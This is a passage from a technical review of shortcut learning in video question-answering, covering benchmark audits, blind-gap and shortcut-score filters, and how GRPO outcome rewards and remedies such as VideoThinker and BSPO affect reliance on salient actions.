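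The 54% is therefore not an estimate of how many questions a model can answer without finding the cause. In the shuffling test, the models still receive every sampled frame. If one of those frames shows the elbow against the shelf, a model could work out what made the shelf fall, and the test would still flag the question. A question could also pass all six tests even if its answer is simply the largest movement in the clip. The shuffling test was only a rough guide even to whether the order of events matters. Of the 1,758 questions that only this test had flagged, the reviewers restored 804 because the order did matter.

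Lim and colleagues also report that 92.7% of questions are solvable if one model's success is enough. That figure means little, because three models guessing independently on all six tests, at the average chance rate of 25.63%, would get at least one right answer on more than 99% of questions. Requiring all three models to succeed is much safer, although about 10% of questions could still count as solvable through guessing alone.

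Another experiment supports the claim that the flagged questions demand less of a model. The researchers gave Eagle2.5, an open 8-billion-parameter model, the correct time segments for 2,945 questions. Its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 50.8% on the questions that had survived the audit, but only from 78.0% to 80.8% on the flagged ones. The flagged questions left less room for improvement, but the model's errors on them also fell by a smaller proportion, about 13% compared with 24%.

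Other audits use fewer tests. *VideoKR* (2026) reports that frontier models could answer more than 35% of the questions in the knowledge-heavy benchmarks MMVU and VideoMMMU from one randomly chosen frame. *Watch Before You Answer* reports that GPT-5, given only the text, scored 48.2% on VideoMME, 41.0% on VideoMMMU and 57.1% on MMVU. Some of those correct answers are lucky guesses. VideoMME questions have four options, so if GPT-5 chose at random whenever it had to guess, it could answer about 31% of the questions without guessing.

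*Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* sorts questions into three groups: those a language model can answer without the video, those a model can answer with shuffled frames, and those that depend on frame order. The storeroom question could fall into the second group whether a model blames the nudge or the jumping. *Video-Index* (2026) compares earlier audits by the shortcuts they cover: the options alone, the question text, leaked test items, single or few frames, and frame order. None of these categories covers choosing between two visible actions.

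### A benchmark on which the video lowers accuracy

Questions about the causes of accidents ought to depend on the footage. Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, checked whether they do in four traffic benchmarks. They used two measures for a whole benchmark with *K* options per question:

Blind Gap = accuracy without video − 1/*K*

Visual Gain = accuracy with video − accuracy without video

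The table gives averages, in per cent, for four open models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model has 7 to 8 billion parameters and received 16 frames per video.

| Benchmark | Without video | With video | Blind Gap | Visual Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 53.25 | 48.64 | 33.25 | −4.62 |
| VRU-Accident | 46.91 | 62.61 | 21.91 | 15.70 |
| SUTD-TrafficQA | 30.89 | 42.71 | 5.89 | 11.83 |
| AccidentBench | 29.97 | 33.05 | 4.73 | 3.09 |

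On MM-AU, all four models did better without the video. InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy fell the most, from 60.33% without the frames to 50.88% with them. Qwen2.5-14B, a language model that can't process images, scored 51.45%, higher than any of the four did with the video. Sparse sampling doesn't seem to explain this, because InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy fell further as the number of frames rose from 8 to 64 and then to 256.

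Every MM-AU question asks "What is the cause of the accident?", and the wrong options are causes of other kinds of accident. The right answers also repeat, and one phrase is correct 234 times. Korkut and colleagues conclude that models exploit such frequent phrases. But the models hadn't been fine-tuned on MM-AU for this comparison, so they may instead have chosen whatever sounded like a common cause of accidents. That would often be right, because common causes are the correct answer more often.

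Either account explains why the models don't need the video, but neither explains why the video lowers their accuracy. Irrelevant things on screen might lead them to wrong options, or a long visual input might make them worse at using the text. The accuracy figures don't show which of these happens, so the result is evidence of a text shortcut but not of a preference for conspicuous actions.

To find the questions responsible, the researchers gave each question *q* a Shortcut Score:

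S(q) = T(q) − V(q)

T(q) measures how well text-only language models answer the question, averaged over the models. Each model gets 0 for a wrong answer and 1 − H/ln *K* for a right one, where H is the entropy of its probabilities over the *K* options. For a right answer, this value is close to 1 when the model is certain and close to 0 when it spreads its probability evenly. V(q) measures how much the video helps video-language models. It is the average, over these models, of the probability of the right answer with the video minus the probability without it, divided by 1 − 1/*K*. The researchers kept questions with a score of at most 0.1.

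This filter could make a salience shortcut worse by discarding the questions that would expose or correct it. Suppose the storeroom question has four options and no text-only model gets it right, so T is zero. In a matched clip, where the jumper lands on the shelf, the video might raise the probability of the right answer from 0.25 to 0.70. V is then 0.6 and the score is −0.6, so the filter keeps the question. In the conflict clip, a model that follows salience moves towards the jumping, and the probability of the right answer might fall from 0.25 to 0.10. V is then −0.2 and the score is 0.2, so the filter discards the question. Korkut and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that the score depends on what the chosen models can already do.

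For text shortcuts, the filter worked on LLaVA-OneVision-8B, a model that wasn't used in the filtering. On MM-AU it kept 836 of 2,453 questions, reduced the Blind Gap from 25.70 to 10.38 and raised the Visual Gain from −0.24 to 7.42. Korkut and colleagues report a Visual Gain of −19.91 for a simpler filter, which drops any question that either of two models answers correctly without the video. But their accuracy figures for that filter, 23.54% with the video and 14.98% without it, give a Visual Gain of +8.56. The same correction for VRU-Accident changes −10.65 to +30.60. With these corrections, the simpler filter had a slightly higher Visual Gain than the Shortcut Score on both benchmarks, though it kept fewer questions.

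### Training only on questions that need the video

An audit of a benchmark can show how much a shortcut could raise scores, but not whether training on such questions teaches the shortcut. Korkut and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on traffic accident data and tested it on the filtered MM-AU questions. Its accuracy with the video rose from 45.81% to 47.37%, but its Blind Gap rose more, from 19.35 to 24.02, so the training mainly improved its ability to answer without the video. On SUTD-TrafficQA, where the wording contains fewer clues to the answer, the same training lowered the Blind Gap and raised the Visual Gain from 12.01 to 18.07.

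*Watch Before You Answer* tests the obvious remedy, which is to remove training questions that a model can answer from the text alone. The researchers started with Video-R1-260K, a popular training set of 263,071 questions about videos and images. They gave GPT-5-mini only the text and options, and kept the 181,710 questions (69.1%) that it answered wrongly. One discarded question asks in which direction a person is pouring cooking oil. The options are the wok, the sink, the floor and the counter, so a model can choose the wok from the text alone.

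They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining questions with GRPO. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on VideoMME, VideoMMMU and MMVU, by the number of frames the models received during testing.

| Frames | Before this training | Trained on all 263,071 | Trained on the 181,710 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54.6 | 52.0 | 56.8 |
| 32 | 56.1 | 53.9 | 58.5 |
| 64 | 57.2 | 53.3 | 59.5 |

The largest gain over training on the full data is 6.2 points, at 64 frames. But training on the full data made the starting model worse, and the gain over the starting model is only 2.2 to 2.4 points. About two thirds of the 6.2-point gain comes from one benchmark, MMVU.

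The comparison may not isolate the effect of the data either. The middle column shows scores for the published Video-R1 model, which had supervised training on a separate set of reasoning examples before reinforcement learning. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with supervised training alone averaged 50.9% at 16 frames, so supervised training could account for much of the drop. Using the same recipe to train one model on the filtered questions and another on an equally large random sample would show how much the choice of questions matters.

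Even if filtering accounts for the whole gain, it targets the language prior and can leave the link between larger motion and cause in the data. In the storeroom example, suppose the wording gives away the answer to a third of the questions, spread evenly over matched and conflict clips. Removing those questions leaves about 600 matched and 67 conflict clips, so the larger motion is still the cause nine times out of ten.

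### When a model takes the shortcut

An imbalance like this doesn't always produce a shortcut. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* shows two conditions that matter, using a setting simple enough for the researchers to control both.

Their simplest model receives a list of numbers standing for a video and predicts a sound. The numbers mix a signal for one of eight events with a signal for one of eight appearances. The sound depends on the event and the distance of the source, but not on the appearance. In a set share of training cases, each event is paired with its own appearance, and in the rest the appearance is random. The researchers then test the model on data in which appearance and event are unrelated.

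When the set share was 90%, the model's error on that test was 0.0021, compared with 0.0012 on data like its training data. The test error rose only to 0.0026 at 95%, but to 0.1816 at 100%. So a small share of exceptions was enough for the model to learn to use the event.

The shortcut wins in the storeroom example, despite 100 conflict clips in 1,000, because the cause is harder to identify there than in the synthetic data. A model that looks for the cause in the storeroom clips is right only 85% of the time, so following salience scores higher. In the synthetic data, a model can recover the event almost perfectly, so relying on appearance scores lower because it fails on the exceptions.

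The researchers also varied how easy the event was to read by scaling its signal while leaving the appearance signal at full strength. With the weakest event signal, the error was 263 times as large when appearance no longer matched the event as when it did. This ratio fell smoothly to 2.7 as the event signal grew stronger. A version with moving handwritten digits showed the same pattern. Once the shortcut failed, a model trained directly on the clips scored 21% when the motion was hard to read and close to 100% when it was easy.

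If this carries over to video-language models, the data can't fully explain the shortcut. A model might learn the shortcut from the same 1,000 storeroom clips if it receives one blurred frame of the nudge, but learn the cause if it receives eight clear ones. Collecting better questions and sampling more frames would then address the same problem. So far, the evidence comes only from small networks that predict sounds, in experiments where the researchers could strengthen the cause by changing a number.

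### Balancing, distractors and counterfactual pairs

The most direct change to the data is to balance clips in which the conspicuous action caused the outcome with clips in which it didn't. In the storeroom example, dropping 334 of the 900 matched clips would bring their share just below the break-even point of 85%. Repeating the conflict clips could do the same without losing data. An even split would be safer, because Hermann and colleagues' results suggest that a model might favor the conspicuous cue even below that point.

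The balance also has to hold within each kind of outcome. In another experiment in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, appearance matched the event perfectly for half of the events and was random for the others. When the test removed this match, the error was 0.0488 for the matched events and 0.0012 for the others. A training set could be balanced overall and still teach a model to pick the largest movement as the cause whenever something falls.

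A different weakness arises when the wrong options describe things that never happened, because a model can reject them by checking what is on screen, without working out what caused the outcome. Distractors taken from the same clip, such as CaST-Bench's video-based distractors, address this. They aren't enough on their own, because if the true cause is usually more conspicuous than the distractor, a model can still find it by picking the most conspicuous option. Plausible options don't remove text cues either. GPT-4o wrote VRU-Accident's wrong options from the right answer and the video's context, and they still left a Blind Gap of 21.91.

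Counterfactual pairs go further by changing the video itself. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, recommends near-identical videos with different answers because a model can't answer both correctly from appearance alone. *TimeBlind* (2026), a benchmark of such pairs, reports that GPT-5 stayed near chance when it received only the question, a single frame or shuffled frames. A similar pair could test for reliance on salience, with the nudge toppling the shelf in one clip, something else toppling it in the other, and the same jumping in both. A model that always picks the jumping would get both clips wrong.

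Pairs can also serve as training data. In the coloured-blob experiment described earlier, the model that kept its accuracy when the colours changed had learned from this objective:

L = ‖f(x, s) − a‖² + λ · E‖f(x, s) − f(x′, s)‖²

Here x is the video, s describes the scene, a is the correct sound and f is the model. The first term penalises wrong sounds. The second penalises any change in the model's output between x and x′, which is the same video with a different appearance (here, the same moving blob in another colour). E is the average over possible replacements, and λ is the second term's weight, which the researchers set to 1.

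The edited videos matter more than the form of the objective. Adding edited examples labelled with the correct sound reduced the error from 0.1827 to 0.0012, and the consistency objective reduced it to 0.0011. The consistency objective does better when labels are scarce, because its second term doesn't need them. With labels for 2% of the examples, its error was 0.0036, compared with 0.0055 for labelled edits.

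In the storeroom, x′ would be the same clip without the jumper, and the answer should still be the nudge. The training set would also need clips without the nudge, in which the shelf stays up, since otherwise a model could satisfy the second term by ignoring the video. Deleting the jumper removes all the misleading features at once, whereas shrinking the jumper would leave the duration and central position in place. This matters because when four features of appearance each matched the event perfectly, leaving any one of them unedited preserved the complete shortcut. The method also assumes that the edit changes nothing else, which is easy to guarantee with a coloured blob but hard with filmed footage.

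None of these measures has had a direct test on salient actions in video question answering.

| Measure | Closest test | What the test covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping questions that text alone can answer | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, three video benchmarks | Language prior |
| Balancing salience and cause | Small networks, synthetic data | Appearance as a cue for sound |
| Distractors from the same scene | Fine-tuning on EgoGapBench's photographs | Visible people's actions, without motion or control of salience |
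| Counterfactual pairs as training data | Small networks, coloured blobs and digits | Colour as a cue for sound |

Fine-tuning on EgoGapBench's items made Qwen3.5-9B much less likely to choose a visible person's action. This is the closest evidence on this question, but the task was to choose what to do next, not to explain an outcome.

### Counterfactual text and the use of visual causes

Writing a counterfactual is much easier than filming one. For the storeroom example, the training target could be "The shelf would have stayed up if nobody had touched it." In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) tested this kind of training in driving and found little sign that it helps a model use visual causes.

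Five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters were fine-tuned on accident videos. Each model learned to report whether there was an accident and whether its own vehicle was involved, describe the scene, and choose to stop, slow down or keep its speed. A second version of each model also learned to write, before choosing, how removing the accident's cause could have prevented it.

With the counterfactual text, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose correctly in 45.7% of the cases that called for stopping, up from 21.7% without it, but in only 45.1% of those that called for keeping its speed, down from 59.3%. It also recognised more of the accidents (75.6%, up from 60.9%) and fewer of the clips without one (32.6%, down from 49.4%). The average of the two rates fell slightly, from 55.2% to 54.1%, so the model became more likely to report an accident without getting better at telling when there was one. In normal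 driving, it chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, up from 25%. The other four models also did better on stopping and on recognising accidents, and worse on keeping their speed and on clips without an accident. Most of these changes were smaller than Qwen2.5-VL-3B's, but VideoLLaMA2-7B changed more on everything except stopping.

Oh and Lee then checked whether the models relied more on the causes they wrote about. The regions that contributed most to Qwen2.5-VL-3B's decisions overlapped with the object that caused the accident by 17.4% without counterfactual training and 17.5% with it. Oh and Lee also hid objects in the frames before the collision. Human participants changed their decisions mainly when the cause was hidden. With counterfactual training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision in 52.4% of cases when they hid the cause, 54.6% when they hid an irrelevant object and 51.9% when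 they hid a patch of background.

Those last figures could obscure a modest reliance on the cause, because if hiding a patch of background changes half of a model's decisions, those decisions are unstable under almost any edit. InternVL2-2B did respond slightly more to the cause than to irrelevant objects, by 4.1 percentage points without counterfactual training and 4.7 with it. Larger models might also learn more from the same text.

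The result counts against written counterfactuals more than against edited videos. A model can learn to write that the shelf would have stayed up without the nudge while ignoring the frames, whereas with a pair of clips the difference is in the frames. But edited videos can have a similar side effect. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* describes fine-tuning MMAudio, a pretrained model that generates sound for video, to respond consistently to recoloured clips. After fine-tuning, turning a clip grey changed the type of sound in 54.2% of cases, down from 70.8%. Playing the clip backwards, which does change the motion, changed the type of sound in 43.1% of cases, down from 58.3%. A video-language model trained in this way might stop blaming the jumper partly because it had become less sensitive to everything in the clip, including the nudge.

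## Whether rewarding correct answers strengthens the shortcut

Flawed questions make a shortcut possible but don't determine how heavily a model will rely on it. Reinforcement learning could turn an occasional shortcut into a fixed habit, because the model is trained on answers it generated itself. Suppose the model sometimes picks whoever moves most as the cause, and in most training clips that person did topple the shelf. A reward based only on the final answer would make this shortcut more common, because a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model compared movements or traced the shelf's fall back to the person who touched it.

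Many developers train video models by rewarding correct answers, and the survey *Video-LMM Post-Training* (2025) describes GRPO as a popular approach to video reasoning. Jiang (2026), in *VIDEOP2R*, argues that a single reward for the whole process makes it hard to correct perception errors separately from reasoning errors. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) reports that text-only models trained with outcome rewards often score well on familiar kinds of problems but reason poorly on unfamiliar ones.

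### How eight answers can favour the shortcut

For example, a model that hasn't settled on either way of answering might answer eight times about a matched clip, in which the jumper lands on the shelf. In four answers it follows the largest movement, and all four are correct. In the other four it tries to trace the cause, and three are correct. Under the GRPO formula, each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65, so the shortcut answers total +1.51 and the tracing answers total −1.51. The model moves from an even split towards the shortcut because one attempt to trace the cause failed.

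On a conflict clip with the same split, all four shortcut answers are wrong and three of the four traced answers are right. The totals are then −3.10 for the shortcut and +3.10 for tracing, so one conflict clip slightly outweighs two matched ones. But the storeroom training set has nine matched clips for every conflict clip, which gives 13.6 towards the shortcut and 3.1 away from it. These sums treat the choice of method as a single decision and ignore everything else in the answers, so they indicate the direction of the change but not its speed.

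If tracing never failed, all eight answers to the matched clip would be right, so their advantages would all be zero. Only the conflict clips would then change the model, and they would push it away from the shortcut. An outcome reward strengthens the shortcut in this example because the model's reasoning is unreliable and conflict clips are rare.

As more of the eight answers follow the shortcut, fewer conflict clips produce any right answer to learn from. *FrameGRPO* (2026) attributes part of this problem to the usual practice of basing all the answers to a question on the same sampled frames. If those frames are insufficient or distracting, every answer may earn the same reward. *FrameGRPO* therefore uses several different samples of frames for one question. In the storeroom example, some of the eight answers could then use a frame that shows the nudge.

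### Video-R1 and the order of frames

In *Video-R1*, Feng, Gong and colleagues (2025) applied to video the kind of training used for DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to produce long chains of reasoning through rewards based on its final answers. They describe this as the first systematic attempt to do so. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 165,000 examples of reasoning written by a larger Qwen model. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on Video-R1-260K, the question set that *Watch Before You Answer* later filtered. About 116,000 of its questions are about videos, and the rest are about images.

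They hoped that reinforcement learning would take the model beyond the rigid pattern-matching that supervised fine-tuning had taught it. They also expected a new problem. Plain GRPO offers no reward for reasoning over time, so a model may learn to answer from a single frame. To prevent this, they had the model answer each video question with the frames in order and again with the frames shuffled, and added a temporal reward:

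r_t = α if p ≥ p̃, and 0 otherwise

Here p is the share of correct answers with ordered frames, p̃ is the share with shuffled frames, and α is 0.3. Only correct answers receive the bonus.

According to the paper's introduction, a model receives the bonus only if it scores higher with ordered frames, but the formula also awards the bonus for a tie. On a matched clip, a model that names the jumper from any frame would answer correctly in both conditions and still receive the bonus.

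Another problem is that the bonus, as written, changes nothing unless the rewards in a group also differ in some other way. Every right answer in the group gets the same bonus, and GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If three answers out of eight are right, each right one gets an advantage of +1.29 whether its reward is 1 or 1.3. The rewards do sometimes differ in other ways, because Feng and colleagues gave partial credit on some tasks and an extra 0.2 for right answers within a set range of lengths.

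The resulting model scored 37.1% on VSI-Bench, a spatial reasoning test, higher than GPT-4o. But a temporal reward, even one that worked as intended, would do little to keep a model from favoring the conspicuous action. The jumper is just as conspicuous in shuffled frames, and a model that follows the order of events closely could still blame the jumping, because it also came before the fall.

### Counterfactual questions that need no counterfactual

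The most direct study of outcome reward on causal questions uses CLEVRER, the dataset of simulated collisions. Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019) generated its 20,000 five-second videos with a physics engine. Cubes, spheres and cylinders slide across a tabletop and knock into each other. They are all the same size, which removes one of the features that make an action salient. A program wrote more than 300,000 questions about the videos. About 220,000 ask what the video contains, and the others ask what was responsible for an event (33,811), what will happen next (14,298) or what would happen without a certain object (37,253).

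The questions about responsibility count one collision as responsible for a later one if a chain of events leads from the first to the second, whether or not the second would have happened anyway, so they don't apply the but-for test. The counterfactual questions come closer, because they ask which events would or wouldn't happen if an object were removed. Each has up to four options, and several can be right. Of the existing models that Yi and colleagues trained as baselines, the best on these questions got 25.1% of them completely right, compared with 86.4% of the descriptive questions. A model that received only the text judged 53.8% of the counterfactual options correctly, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording alone helps little.

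The original video can reveal much more. *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, CVPR 2026) separates "observational" questions, which a model can answer by describing the original video, from "inferential" ones, which it can't answer that way.

In their observational example, a metal sphere hits a metal cube, and the cube then hits a blue metal cylinder. The question asks what will not happen if the rubber object is removed. The right option is a collision between the sphere and the blue cylinder. Those two never collided in the first place, and the rubber object played no part in either collision, so a description of the original video is enough. (The paper's commentary calls the right option a visible collision, but its own list of collisions contradicts this.)

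In the inferential example, a purple sphere hits a yellow cylinder, the cylinder hits a green cube, and the cube hits a metal sphere. Without the cube, the cylinder would hit the metal sphere. That collision isn't in the video, so the model has to infer it.

In the storeroom, a question about removing the jumping would be observational, and one about removing the nudge would be inferential.

Wu and colleagues classify 13,674 of CLEVRER's 18,473 counterfactual training samples (74.0%) as observational. The supplement to *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* gives a smaller figure, 12,191 (66.0%), for samples whose correct answer is directly visible. The shortcut-imitating model described below was trained on this smaller set. The paper doesn't explain the difference of 1,483. The smaller set may include only answers that match a recorded collision, which would exclude correct answers about collisions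 that never took place.

The flaw was known before anyone trained video-language models on these questions with GRPO. *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020) reports that its model, Aloe, scored 75% on all counterfactual questions but 59.8% on the harder ones that a purely descriptive program couldn't answer. The paper adds that recognizing when the original video is enough to answer a question also takes counterfactual reasoning, because it requires knowing that the removed object made no difference. A model that answers such a question correctly may therefore have reasoned about the removal or ignored it.

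### What 1,000 questions did to a small model

To see which habit an outcome reward would favour, Wu and colleagues used GRPO, with a group size of eight, to train the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, released in 2025, on 1,000 samples containing both kinds of question. They then tested the models on counterfactual questions with a single right answer, scoring each of the 11,524 observational and 1,224 inferential options separately.

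The 3B model's accuracy on inferential options fell from 73.9% to 63.1%, while its accuracy on observational options held steady or rose. The paper's text gives no percentages for the 7B model and reports only that larger models are less prone to learning the bias.

A total score would hide the drop of 10.8 points, or about 132 options, because a rise of 1.1 points on the observational options would cancel it. In the paper's main comparison, GRPO on 1,000 samples raised the 3B model's score on single-answer counterfactual questions from 44.7% to 64.9%. Anyone who saw only that increase would conclude that the reward had taught the model to reason about counterfactuals.

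Still, 63.1% is much higher than a model would score if it relied entirely on the shortcut. The paper's examples suggest that an option is inferential when the right judgement conflicts with what the original video shows, so a model that only described the video would get most of those options wrong.

If each wrong option that a model doesn't choose counts as a correct judgement, the model can score well on options while answering many questions wrong. That would help explain why the untrained model's starting score of 73.9% on options was so much higher than its score on whole questions.

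The labels are also slightly uncertain. Under the published sorting rule, an option is observational if its event, or the opposite event when the question contains a word such as "not", is in the list of collisions. By that rule, "the purple object and the metal sphere collide" in the cube example would be inferential, since the list has no such collision, but the supplement labels it observational. Wu and colleagues presumably sorted the options somewhat differently from the way they published.

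### Pushing a model away from the shortcut

Their remedy, VideoThinker, first trains a second model to take the shortcut and then trains the main model to differ from it.

The second model, called the bias model, learns from questions whose condition has been cut, which makes them observational. "Which event will happen if the cylinder is removed?" becomes "Which event will happen?", so the right answer is what the video shows. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 500 such questions for 500 steps, then froze it. They used GRPO without the usual KL penalty so the model could move quickly away from its starting point.

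The main model starts from the same Qwen model and trains for another 500 steps on 1,000 ordinary counterfactual questions. Its objective, which training maximises, is:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t ( min(ρ_it A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_i) + β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_bias) ) ]

Here G is the number of sampled answers, |o_i| is the length of answer i in tokens, and A_i is its GRPO advantage. The ratio ρ_it is the current model's probability for token t divided by its probability when the answer was sampled. Clipping limits how far one update can change that probability. Only the last term, where π_θ is the main model and π_bias is the frozen bias model, differs from ordinary GRPO. VideoThinker adds a KL term that rewards the main model for departing from the bias model, whereas ordinary GRPO subtracts a KL penalty for departing from a reference model.

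This repulsion can push the main model toward the shortcut as well as away from it. Suppose the bias model picks the jumping as the cause 90% of the time on some clip. The added term lowers the main model's rate if it is 70% but raises it if it is already 95%, because either change increases the difference between the two models. A model can also raise the KL divergence by wording the same answer differently. The reward has to correct both effects, but it can't on a clip where all eight answers earn the same reward.

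Training the bias model took about 4.5 hours on one NVIDIA RTX A6000, and training the main model took about 6 hours on two, for a total of about 16.5 GPU-hours. The table shows percentage scores for the resulting model and three other 3B models. VideoRFT had supervised training and reinforcement learning on 110,000 examples.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | With GRPO | VideoRFT | VideoThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
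| CLEVRER, counterfactual | 44.7 | 64.9 | 59.3 | 79.1 |
| MMVU | 52.8 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 56.8 |
| Video-Holmes | 32.5 | 32.3 | 33.0 | 34.3 |
| MVBench | 49.6 | 54.9 | 59.5 | 60.9 |
| TempCompass | 30.0 | 41.4 | 61.0 | 63.5 |
| VideoMME | 52.0 | 50.3 | 45.4 | 52.4 |

VideoThinker scores 14.2 points higher than GRPO on CLEVRER, but the comparison gives one score for all the counterfactual questions, so it doesn't show whether VideoThinker recovers the inferential ability that GRPO had damaged. On VideoMME, VideoThinker scores only 0.4 points higher than the untrained model.

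In ablations, Wu and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, and the results raise doubts about where the gain on CLEVRER comes from.

| Setting | CLEVRER, counterfactual | MMVU |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.9 | 52.0 |
| Push away from the starting model | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Push away from VideoRFT | 75.4 | 53.1 |
| Pull towards the bias model | 74.3 | 52.6 |
| Push away from the bias model, β = 0.001 | 72.8 | 55.5 |
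| Push away from the bias model, β = 0.01 | 79.1 | 56.8 |
| Push away from the bias model, β = 0.1 | 62.2 | 58.4 |

Pulling the model towards the shortcut still beat GRPO by 9.4 points, about two thirds of the full gain. Pushing it away from VideoRFT, which nobody had trained to take this shortcut, gained 10.5. Avoiding the shortcut therefore can't explain most of the improvement on CLEVRER. Part of it may come from dropping ordinary GRPO's pull towards the starting model. A run with no KL term at all would test this, but the ablations don't include one. The nearest is the run with β at 0.001, which was already 7.9 points above GRPO. (The supplement gives 0.001 as the value for the main model, but the headline score of 79.1% belongs to 0.01.)

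The MMVU results fit the explanation better, because only the three runs that pushed the model away from the bias model scored clearly higher than GRPO. But a higher MMVU score doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning about what happened on screen. MMVU tests specialist knowledge, and in *Watch Before You Answer*, GPT-5 scored 57.1% on it from the text alone, slightly more than VideoThinker scored with the video.

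At the largest β, the CLEVRER score fell below GRPO's. Wu and colleagues suggest that strong repulsion made the model unlearn useful knowledge about collisions along with the shortcut. The bias model has such knowledge because it learned to report which objects collided. In the storeroom example, a model pushed too far from one that always names the jumper might fail on the clips in which the jumper did land on the shelf.

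After training on a different dataset, in which only 1.9% of the questions were inferential, VideoThinker averaged 52.3%, compared with 50.3% for GRPO and 50.8% for VideoRFT. The method can therefore help a little even when counterfactual questions are scarce, but an average over general benchmarks can't show that the model had stopped using a shortcut.

### Confidence that owes less to the video

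The shortcut in VideoThinker is a description of the original video. In *Uncovering Shortcut Amplification in Video RLVR*, Liang, Ou and colleagues (2026) study a different shortcut, the language prior. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, here outcome rewards that a simple program can check.

Liang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with GRPO and tested it at intervals on two sets of questions. One set used the original videos. For the other, a video generator replaced the key segments with related clips that no longer supported the answer. The original answer remained among the options, but the correct choice was now "None of the above." As training went on, the gap narrowed between how often the model chose the original answer in the two sets. Liang and colleagues conclude that training strengthened the model's preference for answers that merely sound right.

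This is direct evidence of a change during training, but it is harder to interpret because the right answer is now "None of the above". If that option is rarely correct in the training questions, a model may also learn from the reward to avoid it. A third test set, in which the replacement clip clearly supported one of the other options, would help separate the two effects.

To find out where the model's growing confidence came from, Liang and colleagues measured its entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and close to zero when it is nearly certain of one. They fed Qwen3-VL-8B the correct response to each question, token by token, and averaged the entropy of its predictions with the video (H^v) and without it (H^0). The difference is the visual-conditioning entropy gap:

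G = H^0 − H^v

Both H^v and G fell after training, a pattern called perceptual uncertainty collapse. The model became more certain, but the video reduced its uncertainty by less than before. If training had taught the model to draw more from the video, H^v should have fallen while G rose.

However, a smaller gap doesn't always mean that the video matters less. Suppose H^0 falls from 1.0 to 0.5 during training and H^v falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, but the video still removes 40% of the uncertainty. Entropy also doesn't measure which answer is most probable. A model might assign all its probability to the overloaded shelf when it has only the question, and all of it to the nudge once it receives the video. The gap would be zero even though the video changed the answer. The test with replaced clips doesn't have this weakness, so it is stronger evidence.

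Liang and colleagues also examined the direction of the training updates. For each token, they calculated how much an update toward the correct response would reduce the model's entropy given the video, then subtracted the reduction without the video. This difference shrank as GRPO training progressed, so the updates increasingly sharpened predictions that the model could make from the text. The calculation uses a fixed correct response, whereas the updates in actual training come from answers that the model samples.

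The proposed remedy, Bifocal Self-distillation Policy Optimization (BSPO), keeps the outcome reward but spreads it unevenly over the tokens of an answer. In one part, principle-guided credit assignment, the model compares the right and wrong answers in a group and writes a short principle about what separated them. It then predicts each token of its answers again, with the principle added to the prompt. If the probabilities at a token barely change, that token counts as consistent with the principle and gets more credit in a right answer.

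The other part repeats the predictions after damaging the video. The default is to pick a fifth of the frames at random and shuffle them among themselves. A token whose probabilities change a lot depends on the video, and it too gets more credit in a right answer. In wrong answers, the heaviest penalties fall on tokens that conflict with the principle and don't depend on the video. The two scores combine into a weight:

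w = 1 + λ tanh( sgn(A)(s − c)/τ )

A is the answer's advantage and sgn(A) its sign. The score s measures how much the damaged video changes the prediction, and c measures how much the principle changes it, each relative to the other tokens in the same answer. BSPO sets λ = 0.5 and τ = 1 and keeps w between 0.8 and 1.2, so it can raise or lower a token's advantage by at most a fifth.

The table shows accuracy in per cent after training on 20,000 questions from the Video-R1 set, averaged over three runs.

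| Benchmark | 4B, GRPO | 4B, BSPO | 8B, before training | 8B, GRPO | 8B, BSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 61.6 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 65.4 | 68.2 |
| LVBench | 40.2 | 44.3 | 40.2 | 40.8 | 44.2 |
| TempCompass | 70.5 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 78.7 |
| MVBench | 61.8 | 68.5 | 65.3 | 66.0 | 69.9 |
| Video-MMMU | 71.4 | 77.5 | 72.1 | 74.8 | 78.1 |
| MMVU | 66.1 | 73.0 | 69.7 | 70.2 | 73.3 |

With BSPO, both the entropy gap and the difference between the two test sets grew during training. Leaving out either part of the method lowered the 8B model's score by about 2 points on average. Replacing the shuffling with cropped or blank frames lowered it by about half a point.

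BSPO would probably help less in the storeroom example. A model that picks the jumper as the cause because of the large movement relies heavily on the video, so the test with damaged frames might give the word "jumping" extra credit. BSPO also weights tokens only relative to others in the same answer, so on a matched clip, a right answer based on movement would still get about the same total credit as one based on the touch. If all eight answers are wrong, the model learns no more from them with BSPO than with GRPO.

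### Larger models and better questions

Both groups' results fit the view that larger models are less affected. Wu and colleagues describe their 7B model as more robust. At that size, VideoThinker scored 65.0% on MVBench, slightly above Video-R1's 63.8%, and tied with the 7B version of VideoRFT on TempCompass at 73.7%. BSPO's average gain over GRPO fell from 6.1 points with the 4B model to 3.2 with the 8B model. As the eight-answer example suggests, one reason may be that a model that is better at tracing causes loses fewer rewards on matched clips, so it has less to gain from the shortcut.

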